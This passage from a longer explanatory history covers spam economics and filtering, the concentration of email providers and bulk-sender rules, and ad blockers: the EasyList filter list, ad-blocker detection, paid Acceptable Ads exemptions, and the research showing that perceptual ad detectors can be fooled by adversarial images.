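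The researchers' best guess was that Storm's operators were advertising for themselves. If so, they weren't paying to rent the botnet, and their main cost would have been the labour of two or three good programmers. The researchers saw only about 1.5% of the botnet. If the rest of it did equally well all year, Storm's pharmacy spam would have brought in about $3.5 million. They stressed that this was a single data point and warned others against applying their rates elsewhere.

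So few recipients bought anything that sales should be almost proportional to the share of messages that get past the filters. The table shows the spammer's profit per million messages as that share changes. The $2 column is for a spammer with their own botnet, and uses the sending cost that Reshef and Solan (2005) assumed in *Analysis of Do-Not-Spam Registry*.

| Share passing, compared with Storm in 2008 | Revenue | Profit if sending costs $2 | Profit at $20 | Profit at $50 |
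|---|---|---|---|---|
| A quarter | $1.96 | −$0.04 | −$18.04 | −$48.04 |
| Half | $3.93 | $1.93 | −$16.07 | −$46.07 |
| The same | $7.86 | $5.86 | −$12.14 | −$42.14 |
| Double | $15.72 | $13.72 | −$4.28 | −$34.28 |
| Four times | $31.44 | $29.44 | $11.44 | −$18.56 |
| Eight times | $62.88 | $60.88 | $42.88 | $12.88 |

For a spammer who owns a botnet, profit falls by two thirds if filters halve the share of messages that get through, and to zero if they cut that share to a quarter of what it was. An imperfect filter can therefore end a business with such thin margins. Conversely, a spammer who finds a way to get four times as many messages through can afford to rent a botnet at $20.

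But the effect depends on whose filter improves. Even a perfect filter at Gmail would hardly have reduced Storm's income. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about 0.007% of the pharmacy spam into the inbox, Yahoo about 0.002% and Hotmail none. Gmail and Yahoo together made up about 8% of the addresses on Storm's lists. At those rates, only about 1,060 of the 347.6 million messages would have reached an inbox at either provider, but the pharmacy site had ten times as many visitors. Most of them must have used other providers or found the message in their spam folders.

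### Can better filters bring more spam?

Spam volumes had risen while filters were improving, and *The Effect of Filters on Spam Mail* (Reshef and Solan, 2005) argued that the filters could have partly caused the rise. In its model, some users have good filters and the rest have worse ones, and spammers send the same number of messages to everyone. A small share of users are potential buyers. Each makes at most one purchase a year, and any spam message that reaches them has a small chance of prompting it.

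If everyone has the same filter, a spammer's yearly profit per user, before fixed costs, is:

profit = T × s × (x / z) × (1 − p^(rz)) − d × x

Here s is the share of users who are potential buyers, and T is what each of them spends. The spammer sends each user x messages, at a cost of d per message, and all spammers together send each user z. The filter lets through a share r, so each user sees rz messages, and p is the chance that a potential buyer ignores any one of them. Therefore 1 − p^(rz) is the chance that a potential buyer buys something by the end of the year, and x / z is the chance that this spammer made the sale.

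Spammers keep sending messages until the next one would cost more than it brings in. Reshef and Solan proved that a higher cost per message always reduces the total volume of spam. A better filter always reduces the spam its own users receive. But if sending is cheap enough, a better filter also increases the total volume, and people who keep their old filters get more spam than before.

The effect is easiest to see with a single spammer. In their companion paper, sending costs $2 per million messages, 5% of users are potential buyers who spend $100 a year, and each message has a 1% chance of making one of them buy. If filters let through 4% of spam, the spammer's best choice is to send each user about 17,200 messages a year. If filters improve and let through only 2%, the best choice is about 30,900, or 80% more. The spammer sends more to reach the buyers that the filter now protects, so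 users see only about 10% less spam.

The companion paper, however, assumes 200 competing spammers, and with competition the effect almost disappears. Each spammer also sends mail to take sales from the others, and together they keep sending until they have spent nearly all of the $5 per user that buyers will pay. At $2 per million messages, that buys about 2.5 million messages per user per year, whether the filters let through 4% or 1%. The better filter still increases the total, as the theorem requires, but by far less than one message. Two competing spammers are enough to produce the same result.

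The values are also hard to believe. They imply about 6,800 spam messages per user per day and, with a billion users, revenue of $5 billion a year, whereas Rao and Reiley estimated worldwide revenue at around $200 million. They predict about 6,950 sales from Storm's 347.6 million pharmacy messages, assuming the buyers had not already spent their money that year, but Storm made 28.

These errors affect the conclusion. According to Reshef and Solan, their conclusion held for any filter that let through more than 0.8% of spam, and the best filters of 2005 let through about 4%. Reducing the number of buyers so that revenue from a billion users is $200 million raises the threshold to about 20%. Better filters of the kind available in 2005 would then have reduced the volume of spam, but only very slightly.

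Reshef and Solan called their model simplistic and noted that it omits the filter makers' response. A spammer who sends more is easier to identify, which is why Storm's computers ended up on a blocklist so quickly. Reshef also had a commercial interest in the question because he worked for Blue Security, which ran a do-not-spam registry. The companion paper concluded that a registry would reduce the total amount of spam, whereas better filters would increase it.

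Their result about costs is more reliable, since it doesn't depend on these values. The model predicts more spam whenever sending gets cheaper, and botnets made it much cheaper. This explains the growth of spam up to 2010 more simply than the improvement in filters does.

### How three firms came to hold most of the mailboxes

Rao and Reiley estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times what spammers and their merchants took in worldwide. Because this compares American costs with global revenue, the worldwide ratio would be higher. But much of the cost is the value of people's time, which is hard to measure. In Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?*, Joshua Gans, who had discussed a draft of their paper at a conference, questioned its assumption that each spam takes a user five seconds to deal with. His informal survey suggested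 one second, which would cut the draft's estimate for users' time from $14 billion to $2.8 billion. Adding the draft's estimate of $6.5 billion for anti-spam technology would bring the total to $9.3 billion, about 46 times the published figure for revenue.

Rao and Reiley also reported that the three largest webmail firms increased their market share from 55% in 2006 to nearly 85% in 2012. They linked this to spam. A large provider sees more mail and collects more user votes on what is spam than a small provider facing the same spammers, so it can recognise a new spam campaign sooner. It can also spread the cost of its engineers over more users. If users move to the providers that let through the least spam, the large providers grow and their filters improve further.

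Decent evidence supports the first half of this argument. In the Storm test, a commercial filter at the researchers' own department let 0.131% of the pharmacy spam into the inbox, about 19 times Gmail's share. However, the department had set the filter to be slightly more permissive than usual, and the researchers warned against ranking services on the basis of one campaign. Hotmail's size also gave it the advantage of volunteer labellers.

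The evidence that people changed providers because of spam is much weaker. The rise from 55% to 85% shows only that concentration increased while spam was a serious problem. Gmail also offered far more free storage than its rivals when it launched, and people may have chosen it for that or for its search. Separating these causes would require evidence on whether providers with worse filters lost users faster, or on why people switched.

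Organisations that moved their mail to Google or Microsoft often had other reasons. *Heads in the Clouds* (2021) found that universities adopted suites that combined email with documents, classroom tools or video meetings. Several Dutch universities moved to Microsoft's email between 2018 and 2020 to give staff and students a common platform. Their announcement also mentioned better security, but the study took this to refer to privacy concerns about Google. Email was much less concentrated outside consumer webmail. *Measuring Basic Load-Balancing and Fail-Over Setups for Email Delivery* (2020) found that about 24% of the domains it measured directed mail to Google or Microsoft, though this counts a family's domain the same as a large company's.

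Spam filtering therefore probably contributed to the concentration of email, but nobody has shown how much. This concentration changed the large providers' incentives. As Digitopoly pointed out, a firm whose filter is one of its main advantages over smaller rivals has less to gain than its users do from a permanent solution to spam.

### What small senders pay

Judging senders by their record favours senders who already have one. A person who sets up a mail server at home or on a rented machine starts with none, and may inherit someone else's. Google warns that when senders share an IP address, the behaviour of any one affects the reputation of all. Gmail also limits how much mail it will accept from the address, so if one sender uses up the limit, the others have to stop too.

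Some blocklists include addresses regardless of whether they have sent spam. Spamhaus' *Sender Guidelines* mentions a "Policy Blocklist" of addresses that are not supposed to send mail directly, typically those of home internet connections. This is an effective defence against botnets because it blocks mail sent directly from infected home computers. It also blocks hobbyists who run mail servers at home and have never sent spam, though they can ask for an exception or pay a company to send their mail.

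Blocklist operators usually answer such complaints by saying that they block nothing themselves. They publish a list, and the owner of each mail server decides whether to use it. The Storm data partly support them, since many domains went on accepting mail from listed computers. They can also point to Rao and Reiley's estimate that users would receive 100 times as much spam without private spending on anti-spam technology. Rao and Reiley doubted that email would have stayed popular under those conditions.

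The first argument was more convincing when there were more providers. When a small provider uses a careless list, its customers lose mail and can complain or leave. But a sender whose mail is refused by one of the three largest providers cannot reach a large part of the public, and few of those people will notice and complain.

### The bulk-sender rules

In February 2024, Gmail and Yahoo began requiring good sending practices for mail to their users. Google's rules cover mail to personal Gmail accounts, but not to paid Workspace accounts. Every sender must use SPF or DKIM, and anyone who sends about 5,000 messages or more a day must use both, along with DMARC. These bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing mail with one click. According to Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that reaches 5,000 messages on a single day is permanently classed as a bulk sender.

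Google introduced the penalties gradually. It first returned temporary errors for mail that broke the authentication rules, so that senders could find and fix the problem, and began rejecting some of that mail in April 2024. Microsoft followed with similar rules for Outlook.com, which took effect on 5 May 2025 for domains that send more than 5,000 messages a day. Mail that failed would go to the junk folder at first, and Microsoft wrote on its *Announcements* page that it would start rejecting such mail shortly.

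Google tightened enforcement again in November 2025 without changing its requirements. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) reported a new warning on 3 November that mail breaking the rules would face "temporary and permanent rejections". A year later the position was the same at all three companies, according to *Bulk Sender Rules in Late 2026*, a guide for marketers by Satish M (2026). *IETF Publishes Updated DMARC Specification* (2026) announced that in May 2026 the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the internet's technical standards, had moved an updated version of DMARC onto its formal standards track.

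A bulk sender whose mail fails SPF or DKIM can expect Google to reject it or send it to the spam folder. If the sender omits one-click unsubscribe, or if more than 0.3% of its messages draw spam reports, the listed penalty is that Google will not help with delivery problems. A sender who has gone over 0.3% has to stay below it for seven days in a row before asking for help again. According to Google, spam reports also make a bulk sender's mail less likely to reach the inbox once the rate passes 0.1%, and the effect is stronger at 0.3% or more.

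Percentage limits like these are harder on small senders. Suppose a charity sends its newsletter to 600 Gmail users, and each has a 1 in 2,000 chance of reporting it as spam. One report puts the charity at 0.17%, and two put it at 0.33%. By chance, it will exceed 0.1% in about one mailing out of four and 0.3% in about one out of 27. A retailer that sends to 600,000 people with the same chance of a report will get about 300 reports per mailing, or 0.05%, and will almost never reach either limit. The charity is too small to count as a bulk sender, but Google asks every sender in its guidelines to stay below 0.3%. According to its FAQ, Google offers help with delivery problems only to bulk senders that meet all the rules.

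## 2002–2018: Ad blockers, shared filter lists and paid exemptions

An ad blocker, usually a browser extension, removes advertisements from web pages. Henrik Aasted Sørensen, a Danish programmer, wrote Adblock in 2002 for the browser that became Firefox. Wladimir Palant rewrote a later version in 2006 and released it as Adblock Plus, which became the most popular ad blocker. *The Future of Ad Blocking* (Storey, Reisman and colleagues, 2017) quoted an industry estimate that 11% of people online worldwide and 18% in North America blocked ads in 2016.

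An ad blocker has to remove the ads from a page without breaking the rest of it, whereas a spam filter can reject a whole message.

### How a filter list works

To load a web page, a browser first downloads the page's code, then fetches the pictures, scripts (small programs) and other files the code refers to, often from other companies' servers. A filter list is a shared file of rules that many ad blockers use to determine which parts of the page to block or hide.

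Walls, Kilmer and colleagues, in *Measuring the Impact and Perception of Acceptable Advertisements*, explained the two main kinds of rule with examples from Reddit. An advertising company called Adzerk supplied the ad at the side of Reddit's front page, and this rule blocks it:

`||adzerk.net^$third-party`

The symbols around the name make the rule cover every address at adzerk.net. The last part limits the rule to requests from other companies' pages, so people can still visit Adzerk's own website. When Reddit's page tries to load the ad, the blocker cancels the request, so the browser never downloads the ad.

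Reddit also showed a sponsored link at the top of the page. The link was part of the page itself, so the blocker had no separate request to cancel. A second rule hides it:

`reddit.com###siteTable_organic`

This hides whatever the page's code labels "siteTable_organic", but only on Reddit. The browser still downloads the link, so hiding it saves no data and does not stop anyone from tracking the user.

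A third kind of rule, which starts with `@@`, makes exceptions. The blocker lets through any address that matches one, even if another rule would block it.

None of these rules checks whether something is an advertisement, so a photograph of a lawnmower in a gardening article can disappear because its address contains "/ads/", while a real ad at an unlisted address stays on the page.

### Who maintains EasyList

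Rick Petnel started EasyList, the most popular filter list, in 2005. Users who see an ad or a broken page can report it on a public forum or through their ad blocker. An editor decides whether to change the list, and the blockers download the new version within a few days. The forum has more than 6,000 members, but *Who Filters the Filters* (Snyder, Vastel and Livshits, 2018) found that five people had made 77% of the changes.

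Most ad blockers rely on EasyList. Adblock Plus, AdBlock and uBlock Origin all used it by default, and AdGuard built its own list from it. In *Errors, Misunderstandings, and Attacks*, Alrizah, Zhu and colleagues (2019) put the number of active devices using EasyList at more than 173 million in January 2019. A rival list would have needed tens of thousands of rules, about 30 new ones a day, and enough users to report errors.

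Languages spoken by few people, or by poor people, often lack those users. *Filter List Generation for Underserved Regions* (Sjösten, Snyder and colleagues, 2020) found well-maintained lists for French, German and Japanese, but poor ones for websites in Albania, Hungary and Sri Lanka. The researchers' software generated rules that blocked another 3,349 ads and related files on 6,475 pages from those three countries.

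A shared filter list is even easier to study than a shared spam filter. Lowd and Meek's attacker needed thousands of test messages to find good words, but a website's owner can read EasyList. Sharing also spreads mistakes. Digiday reported that within six months, changes to EasyList broke the buy buttons on one shopping site, Animal Planet's video player and the navigation on Fandom.

Alrizah and colleagues studied nine years of forum reports, from 2009 to 2018. About 18,000 threads reported ads that got through, and about 5,300 reported false positives. Editors took two days on average to fix a reported false positive, compared with six days for a missed ad. But of the 570 false positives that the researchers could recreate from archived pages, more than half had lasted over a month before anyone reported them. Editors had caused about two thirds of these errors, mostly with rules that were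 too broad. In the rest, a web designer had given ordinary content a name or address that an existing rule already covered.

### Rules that never match anything

EasyList grew from 3,250 rules in November 2009 to more than 73,000 in December 2018. Editors seldom remove old rules, and half of the rules they did remove had been on the list for more than 3.8 years.

Snyder and colleagues sent an automated browser to 10,000 websites every day for 74 days in 2018 to measure how many rules still had any effect. The sites were the 5,000 most popular and another 5,000 picked at random from the rest of the top million. The browser opened each site's front page and up to three others. About 90% of the blocking and exception rules never matched a request. Among rules that matched at least once, those added during the study averaged 0.65 matches a day, compared with 6.14 for the older rules. One rule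 from 2010, which blocked certain files with "/ads/" in their address, matched 748,330 times.

People may still need the other 90%. The sample included only about one in 200 of the less popular sites, so the browser probably never visited the site that a given specialised rule was for. It also never logged in. The study left out hiding rules, which made up 44% of the list.

Snyder and colleagues proposed a way to speed up the list while keeping its rare rules. The blocker would check each request against about 3,300 commonly used rules before sending it, then check the remaining 36,000 or so in the background while the page loaded. Any rule that matched would move to the short list, so an ad covered by a rare rule would load only the first time. In their test, this reduced the delay from checking requests by 62.5% and still caught over 99% of what the full list caught. A shorter list would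 help most on iPhones, where Apple limited a blocker to 50,000 rules.

### Websites move their ads

The simplest way to evade a filter list is to change the address it blocks. Snyder and colleagues looked for large files that reappeared at a new address after EasyList blocked the old one. They counted 1,612 moves to a different domain and 84 to the website's own servers. In another 176 cases, the new address dropped the ad's dimensions, and in 73 it dropped a word such as "ad". Some of these companies may have moved their files for other reasons. Across all the files that new rules affected, blocking did not fall back to its earlier level, so most advertisers were not evading the rules.

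A few advertising networks tried much harder to evade blocking. Alrizah and colleagues found that EasyList's editors had added 8,541 domains belonging to one network, PopAds, since September 2016. A new domain has no record until somebody lists it. Some networks generated domain names at random, but EasyList's volunteers ran programs that watched certain websites for new ones, and often listed them the same day. Of the 6,903 advertising domains whose traffic the researchers examined, 52% were inactive three days after being listed, probably because the networks had switched to new ones.

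Facebook kept its ads on its own servers and, from 2016, varied the labels in its page code so that hiding rules would no longer match. EasyList's editors began using a new kind of rule that matches elements by the text or parts inside them. Facebook accounted for 57% of the rules of this kind that Alrizah and colleagues found.

Other websites caused false positives on purpose. They tied their own content to an ad, so any rule that removed the ad also removed the content. This can lead users to turn off their blockers. In a 2018 survey, users said their blockers rarely broke websites, but about half turned the blocker off when it broke a site whose content they wanted.

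### Detecting the blocker

A website can also leave its ads where they are and check for an ad blocker. *The Ad Wars* (Iqbal, Shafiq and Qian, 2017) described how a site's script does this by adding bait to the page, such as an empty box or a harmless file with a name like "advertising.js". A blocker that follows EasyList will hide the box or stop the file from loading. The script then checks whether the file loaded and whether the box still has its proper height. If either check fails, the site treats the visitor as someone who is blocking ads. It can then display a request to turn the blocker off or make a donation, or it can withhold the article.

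EasyList's editors often responded by letting the bait through. The French news site Numerama used a bait file called "ads.js", a name that EasyList blocked everywhere. The editors made an exception for Numerama, so the file loaded and the site's script failed to detect the blocker. But advertisers could also use exceptions to get ads past the blocker. Alrizah and colleagues found a newspaper website that did this by making its ads' addresses match an exception written for a different site. The exception dated from January 2014, and the editors didn't discover the abuse until November 2016.

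The advertising industry encouraged websites to detect ad blockers. In March 2016 its trade body, the IAB, published a guide to dealing with people who block ads and offered its members a detection script. In *Adblocking and Counter-Blocking* (2016), Nithyanand, Khattak and colleagues traced the detection scripts on popular websites to 12 suppliers, including Google and the advertising companies Taboola and Outbrain. At least one of three popular browser extensions could already block half of these scripts.

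Estimates of how widely websites detected ad blockers depend heavily on what researchers counted. Nithyanand and colleagues grouped similar scripts from many sites and read them for signs of detection. *Detecting Anti Ad-blockers in the Wild* (Mughees, Qian and Shafiq, 2017) looked for websites that visibly reacted to a blocker. Iqbal and colleagues checked which sites matched Anti-Adblock Killer, a filter list written to stop detection scripts. *Research finds 52 times more online anti-ad blocking than previously thought* (Stuart, 2018) reported on a study that compared how each site's scripts ran with and without a blocker.

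| Study | Sites checked | What counted as detection | Share of sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mughees and colleagues | Top 100,000 | A visible reaction | 0.7% |
| Iqbal and colleagues | Top 100,000 | A match with Anti-Adblock Killer | 5.0% |
| Nithyanand and colleagues | Top 5,000 | A shared detection script | 6.7% |
| Study reported by Stuart | Top 10,000 | Scripts that ran differently with a blocker | 30.5% |

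Most websites that detected ad blockers did so silently. In the study with the highest figure, over 90% of the detecting sites that researchers checked by hand showed no visible reaction. Publishers may want to know how many readers block ads before deciding whether to confront them.

The growth of detection is harder to measure. Iqbal and colleagues ran old versions of Anti-Adblock Killer on archived copies of the top 5,000 sites and found that matches rose from none in April 2014 to 331 in July 2016. But the list only began in 2014 and grew from 353 rules to 1,811 over the period, so some of the increase comes from the list's better coverage. EasyList's rules against detection matched only 16 of the sites in July 2016.

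### Paying to get through

In 2011 Palant and Till Faida founded Eyeo, the company that now makes Adblock Plus. At the end of that year, Adblock Plus began letting some ads through under a programme called Acceptable Ads. It was on by default, though users could turn it off. Walls and colleagues summarised the criteria as they stood a few years later:

- An ad may not use animation, sound or attention-grabbing images.
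- It may not cover the page's content or interrupt a block of text.
- It must carry a label such as "advertisement" and be easy to tell from the content.
- A banner should not force the reader to scroll down to reach the content.

A company that wanted an exemption applied to Eyeo, which checked its ads against the criteria and then made a private agreement with it. Eyeo added an exception to a second filter list and usually announced it on a public forum, where users could object. Google, Microsoft and Amazon paid, but Eyeo did not say how much. According to Iqbal and colleagues, large publishers paid about 30% of the extra revenue the exemption brought them.

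Suppose a news site loses $200,000 a year because some of its readers block ads. If it switches to plainer ads that meet the criteria and earn half as much, an exemption works out as follows:

- Revenue from exempt ads: $200,000 × 0.5 = $100,000
- Eyeo's fee: $100,000 × 0.3 = $30,000
- Left for the site: $70,000

Eyeo could fairly say that the site would otherwise earn nothing from these readers. It also said that the fees kept the programme running, that smaller sites joined for free, and that about 90% of the companies on the list paid nothing. Users got ads that were less annoying, and the websites they read got some income.

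Some publishers called it "extortion". They objected that the site in this example has to pay $30,000 to show ads to its own readers, when Eyeo's software is what blocks those ads in the first place. Paying companies had to meet the same criteria as everyone else, so the fee didn't buy the right to show bad ads. But a large site might still have to pay even if its ads met every criterion.

There were also doubts about how fairly Eyeo ran the programme. Walls and colleagues examined all 989 versions of the exemption list up to April 2015, when it had 5,936 rules. They found that Eyeo had added exemptions without the usual public notice 61 times, often for large companies. The list also allowed ads on at least 2.6 million parked domains, which are mostly unused addresses filled with advertising links. About 1 million of these belonged to customers of Sedo, a company whose founder was Eyeo's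 main investor.

Some exempt ads did not seem to meet the criteria. Walls and colleagues showed 305 people 15 exempt ads from eight websites. Almost 90% said grids of sponsored links on ViralNova, a site for viral stories, were not clearly distinct from its articles. Opinions on most other ads varied widely, so no single standard would have suited everyone.

The exemptions also created a security weakness. Parked domains used a cryptographic key to prove they were exempt, and the keys were so short that Walls and colleagues could crack one in about a week with eight desktop computers. Their test page then bypassed Adblock Plus completely. Alrizah and colleagues later found no reports of this attack being used on real users.

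German publishers sued Eyeo. The regional court in Hamburg ruled in Eyeo's favour in April 2015, but Axel Springer, the publisher of the newspaper *Bild*, partly won its case in Cologne in June 2016. The higher regional court there held that ad blocking was lawful but that charging for exemptions put unlawful pressure on companies. Germany's Federal Court of Justice overturned that decision in April 2018 and held that neither practice broke competition law. It reasoned that users chose whether to install the blocker, and that publishers could defend themselves by shutting out visitors who used one.

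### Advertising moves into the content

Publishers and advertisers could also make the ad part of what people came to read or watch. Native advertising, such as a sponsored post in a news feed or a paid article, imitates the material around it. In influencer advertising, a company pays someone with an online following to recommend its product.

Filter lists can stop some of this. A grid of sponsored links like the one on ViralNova usually comes from an outside company's server, so one rule can block it on thousands of sites. A sponsored post from the site's own server is harder to block, but editors can hide it if its code differs from that of an ordinary post. A paid article may have the same kind of address and code as any other article. If a video's presenter spends a minute praising a mattress, a filter list can only block the whole video.

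Ad blocking gave companies a reason to advertise in these ways, but they had done so before it was common. Newspapers ran paid articles long before the web existed, and by 2006, when few people blocked ads, a service called PayPerPost was paying bloggers to write about products. *The New York Times* began publishing paid posts in January 2014, as ad blocking was spreading, but publishers also wanted such posts because readers ignored most banners and because a post in a feed suits a phone better than a banner that fills much of the screen.

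The evidence that ad blocking caused the move is therefore mostly circumstantial. Facebook is the clearest case because it announced its 2016 changes as a response to ad blockers, but it had already been putting ads in its news feed for years. The studies by Snyder and Alrizah tracked files, addresses and rules, so they would have missed an advertiser that dropped its banners and paid a YouTuber instead. A better test would compare similar publishers whose readers block ads at different rates, and check whether those with more blocking moved to paid content sooner. Ad blocking probably contributed, but these sources don't show how much.

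As Storey and colleagues explained, American and European rules require that people be able to recognise an advertisement as one. A sponsored post that follows those rules must carry a visible sign, such as the word "Sponsored", and a filter could look for that sign instead of the ad's address.

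## 2016–2019: Ad blockers try to recognise ads by sight

Facebook puts the word "Sponsored" under the advertiser's name on ads in its news feed. In late 2018 the word still looked normal on the screen, but according to the BBC's *Facebook's hidden battle against ad-blockers*, Facebook had split it in the code into pieces of one or two letters and mixed in extra letters that the browser would not display, as in "SpSonSsoSredS". Facebook also added the word to the code of ordinary posts, where users could not see it. An ad-blocking rule that searched the code for "Sponsored" could therefore miss ads and hide posts from friends.

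The dispute had begun on 9 August 2016, when Facebook announced that it would show ads to desktop users who had ad blockers. Adblock Plus responded with one new rule, and Facebook changed its code again. Fortune (2016) predicted that Facebook would always have the upper hand because it could change its code more easily than blockers could respond. Arvind Narayanan and Grant Storey predicted the opposite in Princeton CITP's *Can Facebook really make ads unblockable?*. They pointed out that people still had to be able to recognise the ads, so a program could look for the same signs.

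For the next two years, neither side stayed ahead for long. A spokeswoman for Adblock Plus told Vice that in the summer of 2017 Facebook tried a new way of disguising its ads every few days, then suddenly stopped. When Facebook started again in late 2018, Adblock Plus needed about a month to counter it.

### Four states and three smaller races

In a 2017 paper, Storey and colleagues argued that this kind of contest would not escalate forever. They described it as having four states that a user and a publisher can be in.

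| State | What has happened | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The user sees the ads | Publisher |
| 2 | The blocker hides the ads, and the publisher doesn't know | User |
| 3 | The publisher has detected the blocker | Publisher |
| 4 | The blocker hides the ads and has disabled the detection | User |

Suppose Maya reads a local newspaper online. She sees its ads (state 1) until she installs a blocker that hides them (state 2). The newspaper then disguises its ads, which returns her to state 1 until the blocker improves. This cycle can repeat for years, as it did on Facebook.

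The newspaper can also add a script that detects the blocker, and withhold its articles until she turns the blocker off (state 3). Her blocker can then hide from the script, which returns her to state 2, or find the script and disable it, which puts her in state 4. If the newspaper then rewrites the script so that the blocker no longer recognises it, she is back in state 3.

The six moves form three smaller arms races, over disguised ads, concealed blockers and disguised detection scripts. The newspaper has no further move because its script cannot disable the blocker in return.

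### Why they expected the race to end

Storey and colleagues based their forecast on two premises. One was the legal requirement that people be able to recognise an ad, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), a consumer protection agency, enforces in the United States. A blocker that looks for the industry's standard label would still catch an ad that moved to a new address, so the industry would have to agree on a new label to get ads past it. The blocker's developers would also have much less to maintain, because their work would grow with the number of label designs, not the number of websites.

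The other, technical premise was that a browser extension runs with more privileges than the scripts on a page, so it can change what those scripts find when they inspect the page. Storey and colleagues built a blocker that covered ads with blank boxes and altered 40 browser functions to hide the boxes from a page's scripts. When they tried it on 50 websites known to detect ad blockers, it hid the ads on all of them and no site detected it. A script could still detect that some extension had altered the browser, but could not determine what the extension was for.

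Disabling the detection scripts also worked on all 50 sites. But the sites used 40 different implementations, so the researchers had to write nearly as many countermeasures. They concluded that concealment gave users the better chance of winning.

The technical premise depends on users controlling their browsers. Storey and colleagues acknowledged that a browser maker funded by advertising might not cooperate, but they expected that enough others would. Google and Apple later limited what extensions could do in their browsers.

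From the start, ad blockers could not rely on the law to ensure that every ad was labelled. When the researchers examined 173 ads on 20 news websites, 37 had no label. They expected that share to fall as the industry matured. They also thought publishers would hesitate to obscure the labels, partly because doing so would interfere with screen readers, which read pages aloud to blind people.

Facebook obscured its label anyway. Quartz reported in 2020 that for nearly two years, screen readers had read the label as gibberish or spelled it out letter by letter. Facebook fixed the problem after journalists asked about it. Blake Reid, a law professor, told Quartz that the missing labels raised the question of whether Facebook was deceiving people under the FTC's rules. But in 2021, The Markup's *Facebook rolls out news feed change that blocks watchdogs from gathering data* described another code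 change that interfered with screen readers. The law did much less to deter Facebook from hiding the label from blind users than from sighted users, who would have noticed at once.

### From matching a logo to reading screenshots

Perceptual ad blocking recognises ads by what a person would see on the page, not by the page's code or web addresses. Storey and colleagues released a tool of this kind in April 2017, which highlighted ads but did not remove them. On Facebook, it looked for boxes about the size of a post and then for the word "Sponsored" or a link to Facebook's page about its ads. It identified all 50 ads in their test.

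On other websites, the tool looked for AdChoices, a small icon that many advertising companies put in the corner of ads based on a person's browsing. Companies draw the icon slightly differently, so the tool looked for approximate matches. It shrank each picture to a small grid, recorded whether each square was lighter or darker than the average, and counted a match if the pattern differed from the official icon's in only a few squares. On 100 news sites, it found 208 of 212 ads with the icon and wrongly flagged 3 of 241 other frames. But only 107 of the 173 ads in the smaller sample used AdChoices, so even perfect recognition of the icon would have missed 38% of them.

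The tool still relied on the page's code to find the words and pictures it examined. Facebook's scrambled label could fool it, as could the common technique of storing several logos in one image file and displaying only part of it. A blocker could avoid these problems by examining the page as it appears on screen.

In June 2018, Adblock Plus tried to recognise ads by sight with Sentinel, a neural network (a program that learns patterns from examples). It invited people to send in screenshots of their Facebook feeds to train Sentinel to spot the ads. Another project, Percival, put a neural network inside the browser to check whether each picture was an ad just before it appeared.

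### Changes too small to see

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a classifier misjudges it while people notice little or nothing. If x is the original picture, the attacker looks for a small alteration δ that makes the classifier misjudge x + δ. The attacker usually limits how much any one pixel may change.

A simplified detector shows how such small changes can matter. Suppose it multiplies the brightness of each of 10,000 pixels, from 0 to 1, by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results, and reports an ad if the total is above zero. One ad scores 0.5. The attacker darkens every pixel with a positive weight by 2/255, two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image, and brightens the rest by the same amount.

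- Effect of each pixel: 0.01 × 2/255 ≈ 0.000078
- Effect of all 10,000: about 0.78
- New score: 0.5 − 0.78 = −0.28

Slight changes to an ad's pixels can stop the detector from recognising it, though the picture looks the same to a person. Spammers similarly added innocent words to their messages, but readers could see those words. A picture has thousands of pixels, and changing each one can shift the detector's result a little.

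Real neural networks are more complicated than a single sum. But an attacker with a copy of the network can calculate which way to change each pixel to lower the score, make a small change, and repeat until the network gets the answer wrong.

Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018), in *AdVersarial*, used this and related methods against seven visual ad detectors, testing them on material from ten leading news websites. Sentinel was unreleased, so they trained a screenshot detector of the same type and had it attacked by people who had not built it.

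| What the detector looked for | Missed before the attack | Alteration that defeated it |
|---|---|---|
| AdChoices logo, by light and dark squares | 3 of 41 | Up to three transparent rows or columns |
| AdChoices logo, by edges and corners | 0 of 17 | Faint changes to the logo |
| The word "AdChoices", by reading text | 1 of 17 | Faint changes to the logo |
| AdChoices logo in an ad frame, by neural network | 5 of 29 | At most 4/255 per pixel |
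| Ads in frames, by neural network | 21 of 39 | At most 2/255 per pixel |
| Large ads in frames, by Percival's network | 3 of 33 | At most 2/255 per pixel |
| Ads in a screenshot of the whole page | 6 of 30 | A pattern that was 99% transparent |

All seven attacks succeeded every time. The samples were small, and some of the detectors were poor to begin with, so a much better detector might have been harder to fool. But the attacks worked against very different detection methods, including some that used no neural network.

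The attack on the screenshot detector was the hardest to design because a publisher controls most of the page but usually not the ads, which come from another company's server and change from visit to visit. The researchers computed one pattern that worked on 200 screenshots of news pages with many different ads. When they laid it over pages from websites they had not used in making it, the detector missed every ad. The pattern was a 20-kilobyte image repeated across the page, and readers could still click on everything beneath it. Any publisher could have reused it, so one attacker could have helped thousands of publishers, much as a few EasyList volunteers had protected millions of users.

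Tramèr and colleagues also designed a page footer that made the detector falsely report ads on 19 of 20 pages. A publisher could use such a footer as bait to detect the blocker, although Storey and colleagues had treated disguising ads and detecting blockers as separate races.

### Jerry's picture hides Tom's post

In another demonstration, a Facebook user called Jerry uploads a slightly altered picture. It appears near an ordinary post by Tom, and the detector marks Tom's post as an ad. The blocker would then hide Tom's post from any of its users whose feeds contain the two posts together.

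The attack works because the detector uses the whole screenshot to locate each ad, so pixels in Jerry's picture can affect whether it classifies Tom's post as an ad. Facebook doesn't let Jerry remove Tom's posts, but the blocker can remove anything on the page, so Jerry tricks it into removing one. Tom would probably not find out, since his post would look normal on his own screen unless he used the same blocker.

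### Why it helps to have a copy of the filter

An ad blocker runs on the user's computer, so a publisher can download it too. With a copy of the filter, Lowd and Meek's spammer could have run thousands of tests with almost no effort and without the mail provider seeing any of them. A publisher can also spend days preparing a picture, while the blocker has to judge it before the reader loses patience.

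Tramèr and colleagues compared this with CAPTCHAs. Programs can solve many of these puzzles but may still fail to recognise a distorted ad label. A CAPTCHA's designer doesn't have the program that will try to solve it, so the distortion has to defeat programs in general, while a publisher only has to defeat one known detector. A CAPTCHA solver also doesn't need to avoid detecting words where there are none, whereas a blocker that detects ads everywhere will break the page.

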